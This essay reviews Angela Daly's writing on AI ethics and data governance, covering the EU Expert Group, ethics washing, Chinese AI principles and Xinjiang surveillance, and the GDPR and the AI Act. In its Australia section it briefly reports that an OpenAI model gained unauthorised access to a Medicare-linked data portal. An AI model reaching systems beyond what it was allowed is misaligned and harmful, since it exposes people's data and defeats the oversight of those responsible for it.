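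Few of the documents question whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose, though the red lines would have done so. San Francisco did question one such use in May 2019, when it barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, although the police apparently weren't using it. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for a legal moratorium on facial recognition until there was a proper law to govern it. Both examples came from public bodies with an interest in restraint rather than from national AI strategies.

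### Weak norms and window dressing

The 2019 report sets two conditions for effective AI ethics. Ethicists should make only weak normative claims, pointing out blind spots and neglected issues without ruling universally on right and wrong, and they should stay close to the people who build the systems. The authors think that strong claims backfire because people who feel constrained from outside tend to do more of what they are supposed to avoid, and that distant critics can make radical demands but rarely change anything. Near the end of the report, they warn that ethics without the force of law may be "window dressing".

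Both claims could be true if they describe different jobs. Suppose engineers at a hospital are building a tool that ranks patients by how urgently they need care. An ethicist on the team notices that the tool measures need by past treatment, so patients whom doctors neglected look healthier than they are. The engineers correct it, and a list of prohibitions would have added nothing. If the hospital's managers then decide to sell the rankings to insurers, the ethicist can object, but only a law can stop them.

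This division of labour is sensible, but the report does not propose it. Its conditions apply to AI ethics in general, and the Expert Group met both. Nearly half the group's members came from companies, and its final text replaced prohibitions with tensions to weigh. By the report's own standard, the guidelines should have been a model of effective ethics, yet they are its main example of ethics washing. The report also cites no evidence for its claim about backfiring, which would count against binding law as well if it held in general. But seat belt laws constrain drivers from outside, and most drivers came to wear seat belts.

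The authors omit the passage from the revised chapter and give no reason there. They add the idea of "law washing", meaning that a rule can be legally binding and still fail to prevent unethical uses of AI. Their examples are the American order, whose legal force worked against regulation, and Robodebt. They conclude that determining a norm's "goodness" requires judging both its form and its substance, and they refer the reader to *Good Data*, whose editors had left that word undefined.

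### The case for voluntary principles

Legislation takes years, and a parliament that regulated AI in 2019 would have had to guess at much of what it was regulating. Governments can agree on principles quickly, and rival governments that refuse a treaty will sometimes sign a declaration. When a company publishes its principles, employees, customers and journalists can also judge it by its own stated standards.

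The best argument for voluntary principles is that they can prepare the way for law. Germany's Data Ethics Commission set out 75 rules, another group of experts worked out how organisations could put such principles into practice, and a third proposed certificates and consumer labels for AI products. In the revised chapter, Daly and her co-authors suggest that the certification proposals might be forerunners of legal requirements. A body that certifies AI has to decide how much explanation is enough and who checks it, and legislators can adopt its decisions. The EU also moved from guidelines to law, though not smoothly. Its 2020 White Paper proposed binding rules for high-risk uses, and the AI Act followed. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the Expert Group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own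 experts when it wrote the White Paper.

Wagner was less hopeful about how the change happens. He expected the Commission to make its ethical commitments binding only once enough people had broken them, and publicly enough. On this view, companies that respect the principles remove the pressure for a law, while people have to suffer harm before anyone else gains an enforceable right. Wagner does not reject ethics, and he offers six conditions for taking an initiative seriously:

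- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in it
- independent outside oversight
- openness about how its authors reached their decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear account of what happens when its commitments conflict with the law

The Expert Group's guidelines fell short in at least two ways. No outside body checked whether anyone followed them, and outsiders learned why the red lines had been removed only because members of the group talked to journalists.

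### The United States, India and Australia since 2019

American federal policy on AI has changed direction repeatedly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in December 2025 signed another that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This extended the paradox that Daly and her co-authors had noticed in the 2019 order. They had not foreseen the importance of the states. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The 2019 report included San Francisco's ban, but the chapter omits it and covers only federal policy.

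India published AI principles after settling its data protection law, as Daly and her co-authors had expected. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the information technology ministry issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025. One of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and the ministry saw no need at that stage for a separate AI law. Daly and her co-authors had criticised the wide exceptions for the state in an earlier draft of the data law. The final Act still allows the government to exempt its own agencies, so it offers little protection against the facial recognition they described.

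On 10 November 2026, seven years after the Australian government published its voluntary AI principles, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator and mandatory standards for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In June an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly, or face significant penalties. Parliament has not yet passed these measures.

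The sequence of events in Australia fits Wagner's account better than the hopeful one. The government acted after a breach, and most of the planned duties have little to do with the fairness and contestability in its 2019 principles. They look more like what the EU and California already ask of the same companies, which supports the view of Australia as a follower. Albanese would not describe it that way, and in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, he warns against handing control of national sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies".

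The breach also shows a drawback of studying only narrow AI. A model that enters a government system without permission is very different from the independent machines in Metzinger's deleted section, but it resembles them more than it resembles a biased facial recognition tool. The 2019 principles contain little about such a model.

Albanese rules out, at least for AI as a whole, the question that Daly and her co-authors found missing from most AI strategies. In a July 2026 speech published by PM Transcripts, he said that no government could "press pause" on AI and that his would not want to. But ministers promised that month to work on a framework for the government's own automated decisions, according to Fraser (2026). In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission had urged the government to consider such a framework.

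## China and Europe: stated values and actual practice

Of the four large powers that Daly and colleagues compared in 2019, China and the EU had written the most about AI ethics, and both wanted to influence rules beyond their borders. Daly then wrote an essay on Chinese surveillance and a chapter on European data protection law, both as sole author, and in each she compared official promises with what governments and companies were doing.

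### China's principles in 2019

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The council wanted laws, regulations and ethical norms for AI by 2025, and hoped China would help set international standards or even lead that work. Three sets of principles followed in May and June 2019.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles with support from leading universities and the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The principles encourage research on how people and AI can work together, as a response to the risk of unemployment, and call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also ask policymakers to prepare for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most tasks. On this subject the Chinese text went further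 than Europe's Expert Group, which had just cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, led by an academy under the industry ministry, drafted a Joint Pledge on self-discipline. Most of the pledge could have come from any country, except for the term "self-discipline" and the demand for AI to be "secure/safe and controllable", which the China analyst Graham Webster linked to wider trends in Chinese digital governance. "Controllable" could mean that operators can switch a system off or that the state can direct it.

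An expert group set up by China's science ministry then published eight governance principles. One of them, "agile governance", means dealing with problems promptly as AI changes, because Chinese laws can take so long to pass that the technology has moved on. Daly and her co-authors thought this idea might be new. The EU's Expert Group also wrote of "agile policy-making", but mostly when discussing regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

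The eight principles also call for international cooperation, with "full respect" for AI development in other countries. Daly and her co-authors contrast this with American plans to write rules at home and share them with everyone else. They are right that the tone differs, but "full respect" could also mean that no country should criticise how another uses AI.

Hong Kong, where Daly was working, had its own legal system and data protection law. In 2018 its privacy commissioner asked companies to be "Respectful, Beneficial and Fair" with data, in a framework developed with industry. The framework evidently did not settle public fears. In 2019 protesters took smart-city equipment apart to look for hidden functions, as Hoyng and Chong (2022) recount in *New, Old, and Uncertain Futures*.

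### Facial recognition in Xinjiang

Daly's essay *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* was published in October 2019 in Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch), an annual survey of digital rights. It is about Xinjiang, the region in north-west China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Daly cites an estimate that the state had interned up to a million people in camps there. The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres.

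Her evidence comes from journalists and other scholars. Urumqi's railway station installed automatic gates with facial recognition in 2016. Hikvision, a camera maker, won surveillance contracts in Xinjiang worth more than $290 million, and mosques were among the places with smart cameras. A database from the company SenseNets held face records and identity scans for about 2.5 million people, mostly in Urumqi, a city of about 3.5 million. Another company, CloudWalk, advertised software that it claimed could recognise "sensitive" groups of people.

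Daly contrasts these facts with the promises in China's constitution, the Joint Pledge and the eight principles. The constitution guarantees equality between nationalities and freedom of religious belief, but nobody can enforce those rights in court unless ordinary laws repeat them. The Joint Pledge and the eight principles both promise fairness, and she argues that the state bodies, companies and academics behind this technology would not meet that standard. Some people had links to both the drafting of principles and the surveillance technology. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent technology investor, reportedly made a written submission to the group that drafted the eight principles, and his firm had invested in Megvii, which reportedly supplied surveillance systems in Xinjiang. This doesn't show that Lee approved of how anyone used those systems.

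Daly's essay gives little attention to foreign companies. It names the American chipmaker Qualcomm as an investor in SenseTime, another reported supplier, but does not discuss what such an investor should do. SenseTime later openly admitted that its software was in use in Xinjiang, according to the New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China*. Europe had suppliers of surveillance tools as well as buyers. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold such tools to Chinese customers, including police bodies.

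Daly was more concerned with exports from China. She listed Ecuador, Zimbabwe, Pakistan and Germany among the destinations, and wanted other countries to block technology that may have been developed in Xinjiang. A few weeks before the essay came out, the United States had put Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii on a trade blacklist, but that list restricts what American firms can sell to these companies, so it does not stop them from selling cameras to Ecuador.

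She also insists that the West has no right to feel superior. Citing her article with Mann, she writes that Western states also aim surveillance at racial and religious minorities, and she adds that their governments publish ethical principles they ignore. This is a useful warning to readers who see abusive AI as a distinctly Chinese problem, but it passes over two differences. In the American cases that campaigners cite most often, facial recognition misidentifies Black people more than white people, a harm that better software reduces, whereas software designed to pick out Uyghurs does more harm the better it works. People in democracies can also sometimes stop a scheme, as an Australian benefit recipient did when she took Robodebt to court.

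It is also unclear how much of the repression depended on AI. Daly cites the scholar James Leibold, who found that machines and human labour in Xinjiang did not always work well together, and that the harsh climate damaged the equipment. *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* (Yang, 2019) examines the vast police database at the centre of the system. Facial recognition cameras supplied some of its data, but Yang questioned the common description of it as AI-driven "predictive" policing. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app police used to enter data and found that officials also recorded details such as unusual electricity use.

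Daly's boldest demand is a worldwide ban on facial recognition. This would stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces, yet it would not affect a database of electricity use and police interviews. A ban on live identification in public places, or on sorting people by ethnicity, would be easier to defend. Her demand also differs sharply from the advice in a report she had co-written four months earlier, which was that ethicists should make only weak normative claims. Xinjiang is a good argument against that advice, since an ethicist who quietly pointed out blind spots to the makers of surveillance software might only have helped them improve it.

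### Binding rules in China

The 2019 principles had no legal force, but China has since adopted several binding laws and rules. The Personal Information Protection Law, which resembles the GDPR in many ways, took effect in November 2021. The internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and its rules on synthetic media and public generative AI services took effect in 2023. Rules on labelling AI-generated content and on facial recognition followed in 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI directly. As of late 2026, China has no general AI law.

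"Agile governance" turned out to be a fair description of this method. China's generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

China's rules bind companies much more tightly than the police. Providers of generative AI must prevent discrimination by ethnicity and belief and uphold "core socialist values". The Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras to identify people in public places for public security, the government's justification for its surveillance in Xinjiang. Companies now risk a penalty if they use algorithms to overcharge loyal customers, but the rules have given very little new protection to a Uyghur whom a camera singles out at a station. Daly and her co-authors' idea of "law washing" describes this better than "ethics washing" does.

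### Two readings of the GDPR

Daly's chapter on Europe appeared in *Critiquing communication innovation* (2022), a book on new media in a world that Silicon Valley no longer dominates alone. In the title, she asks whether the GDPR is "neoliberal business-as-usual" or "post-surveillance capitalism with European characteristics". She uses "neoliberalism" to mean solving social problems through competitive markets, usually with light regulation. Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict behaviour, and sell advertisers the chance to act on the predictions. Post-surveillance capitalism would no longer depend on that model.

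The hopeful reading starts from Snowden's leaks in 2013, which showed that American agencies were gathering data through companies such as Google and Yahoo. Companies collect data for profit, and governments find it convenient that the data exists. Daly borrows the phrase "invisible handshake" for this shared interest. The GDPR limits the companies' part in this by giving people rights over their data and allowing fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

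The leaks explain only part of this. They weakened business lobbyists' influence over the European Parliament, but the European Commission had proposed the GDPR in January 2012, well before they happened. The GDPR also does not regulate intelligence agencies, because national security is largely outside EU law, so the governments' side of the handshake remained.

Daly traces her neoliberal reading of the EU back to the 1990s, when the EU began mixing industry self-regulation with social aims. She thinks the 2008 financial crisis gave it a chance to change course, but it imposed austerity instead. The GDPR continues the mix of self-regulation and social aims, because a company can still gather a great deal of data if it has a legal ground and follows the procedures. Daly writes that the regulation also seems to have consolidated Google's power in practice.

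She concludes that the GDPR is a hybrid, closer to business as usual. She calls this "regulatory capitalism", in which rules both restrain markets and help them spread. The EU lost the race to invent the technology, but it uses its large market to set standards for American and Chinese companies, an influence known as the Brussels Effect. The result may be more privacy-friendly products and a milder surveillance capitalism within Europe. At the end of the chapter, according to Lu (2023) in *Critiquing Communication Innovation*, Daly asks activists and others to imagine and build postcapitalist alternatives, with law helping to create the conditions for them.

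Meta's next steps look very much like a milder surveillance capitalism, in which the GDPR changed the terms on which the company did business but left its business model in place. In July 2023 the EU's highest court largely rejected Meta's argument that its contract with users justified personalised advertising. That November Meta gave Europeans a choice between accepting the tracking and paying at least €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in 2025 under a separate law on large platforms.

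The chapter is weaker on China, which Daly uses as a contrast. She describes the Social Credit System as scoring companies and individuals with algorithms managed by the central government. There is no such national score for individuals. The system consists mostly of blacklists, such as one for people who defy court judgments, along with company records and local experiments. The book's editors, Hoyng and Chong, also warn against treating social credit as uniquely Chinese, and compare it with American credit scoring and Uber and eBay ratings.

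### Consent and the cost of compliance

Ivan Manokha makes a more specific case against the GDPR in an article for E-International Relations. When a website asks for consent, the visitor has to judge the risk, and Manokha regards this transfer of responsibility to individuals as typical of neoliberal government.

Manokha's account doesn't cover the whole law. Companies often don't need consent, and even with consent they must keep the data secure and collect no more than they need. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* points out that the GDPR states its aims in terms of data protection and largely avoids the word privacy. Its duties can therefore protect people who have never read a consent notice. But Manokha is right about online advertising, where users usually do have to make the choice themselves. Daly's argument covers more, because Google could still control a market in which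 every consent notice was perfect.

The opposite complaint is that the GDPR burdens companies too much. *Handling Data Power While Improving Competitiveness* (2025), from the Martens Centre, the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act make entrepreneurs spend time and money on legal work, a small disadvantage that compounds over the years. Both this argument and Daly's seemingly opposite view depend on compliance taking a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A start-up that earns €1 million and spends €200,000 a year on compliance loses a fifth of its revenue, while a company that earns €100 billion could spend a hundred times as much and lose 0.02 per cent.

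Some evidence supports this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. Daly's claim about Google therefore holds best in advertising, which is also the market that matters most to surveillance capitalism.

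EU rules also burden countries that had no vote on them. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, urges poorer countries in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) to adopt flexible rules of their own instead of submitting to the EU. Daly would want very different rules, but in 2019 she and her co-authors raised a similar worry about large powers writing AI policy for everybody. Gstrein and Zwitter (2021), in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, conclude that the law's reach abroad rests on power and does not promote European values sustainably. Daly's account of the Brussels Effect, in which foreign companies comply because they want European customers, suggests much the same.

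### Digital sovereignty and industrial policy

Governments mean different things by digital sovereignty. ECDPM's *Global approaches to digital sovereignty* (2023) describes China's approach to data as state-centred, the American approach as corporate self-regulation with attention to national security, and the European approach as protection of individual rights.

The German strategy that Daly and colleagues examined in 2019 combined rights with industrial ambition. The datasets behind "AI Made in Germany" were to be subject to "data sovereignty" and "informational self-determination", a German legal idea that people should decide what happens to information about them. The strategy also promised a hundred new professorships and twelve research centres. Its industrial aims can conflict with those rights, because a German company that trains AI on hospital records in Munich may increase Germany's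 control over its data without giving the patients more control over theirs.

Keeping data under European control has also proved difficult. In 2020 Germany and France backed Gaia-X, a plan for European data infrastructure that would need no foreign services. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba soon joined, and Scaleway, a French cloud company that helped found it, left in 2021.

Daly may favour more local control. The University of Dundee lists an August 2023 media contribution by her under the headline "Best solution would be to build a Scottish-based system". The headline is slight evidence because it doesn't name the system, but the preference would fit her call, with Devitt and Mann, for AI infrastructure that communities control. A Scottish system would keep data away from foreign companies, though a public body in Edinburgh can also ignore the people whose records it holds.

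In May 2025 Daly gave a talk on governing data for AI in the UK and the EU, whose rules were diverging. The UK relaxed its limits on automated decisions that year, but it has to keep its law close enough to the GDPR for the EU to let personal data flow freely between them. The UK is therefore still subject to the Brussels Effect, although it left the EU partly to write its own rules.

The EU, meanwhile, is trying to develop its own AI as well as regulate AI made by others. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had argued that such spending should serve the public interest and not just competitiveness.

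The AI Act is a harder test of Daly's view of Europe because it makes law of some red lines that the Expert Group dropped. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and systems that infer a person's race or religion from their face, which would cover much of what CloudWalk advertised. But the ban on inferring such traits has an exception for law enforcement, the Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and these were the kinds of use that mattered most in Xinjiang. The Act also does not stop a European company from exporting a system that would be illegal in the EU.

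In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and change the GDPR so that companies could more easily train AI on personal data without consent. It would also reduce the number of cookie notices, which would spare people some of the decisions Manokha complains about but give them less say unless companies took on stronger duties in return. The proposal supports Daly's judgement that European regulation tends to favour the market, and suggests that she overestimated how firmly the EU would hold to its own standards. The Commission presented it as help for European business, but it could also help Google and Meta, which hold more personal data to train on than most companies.
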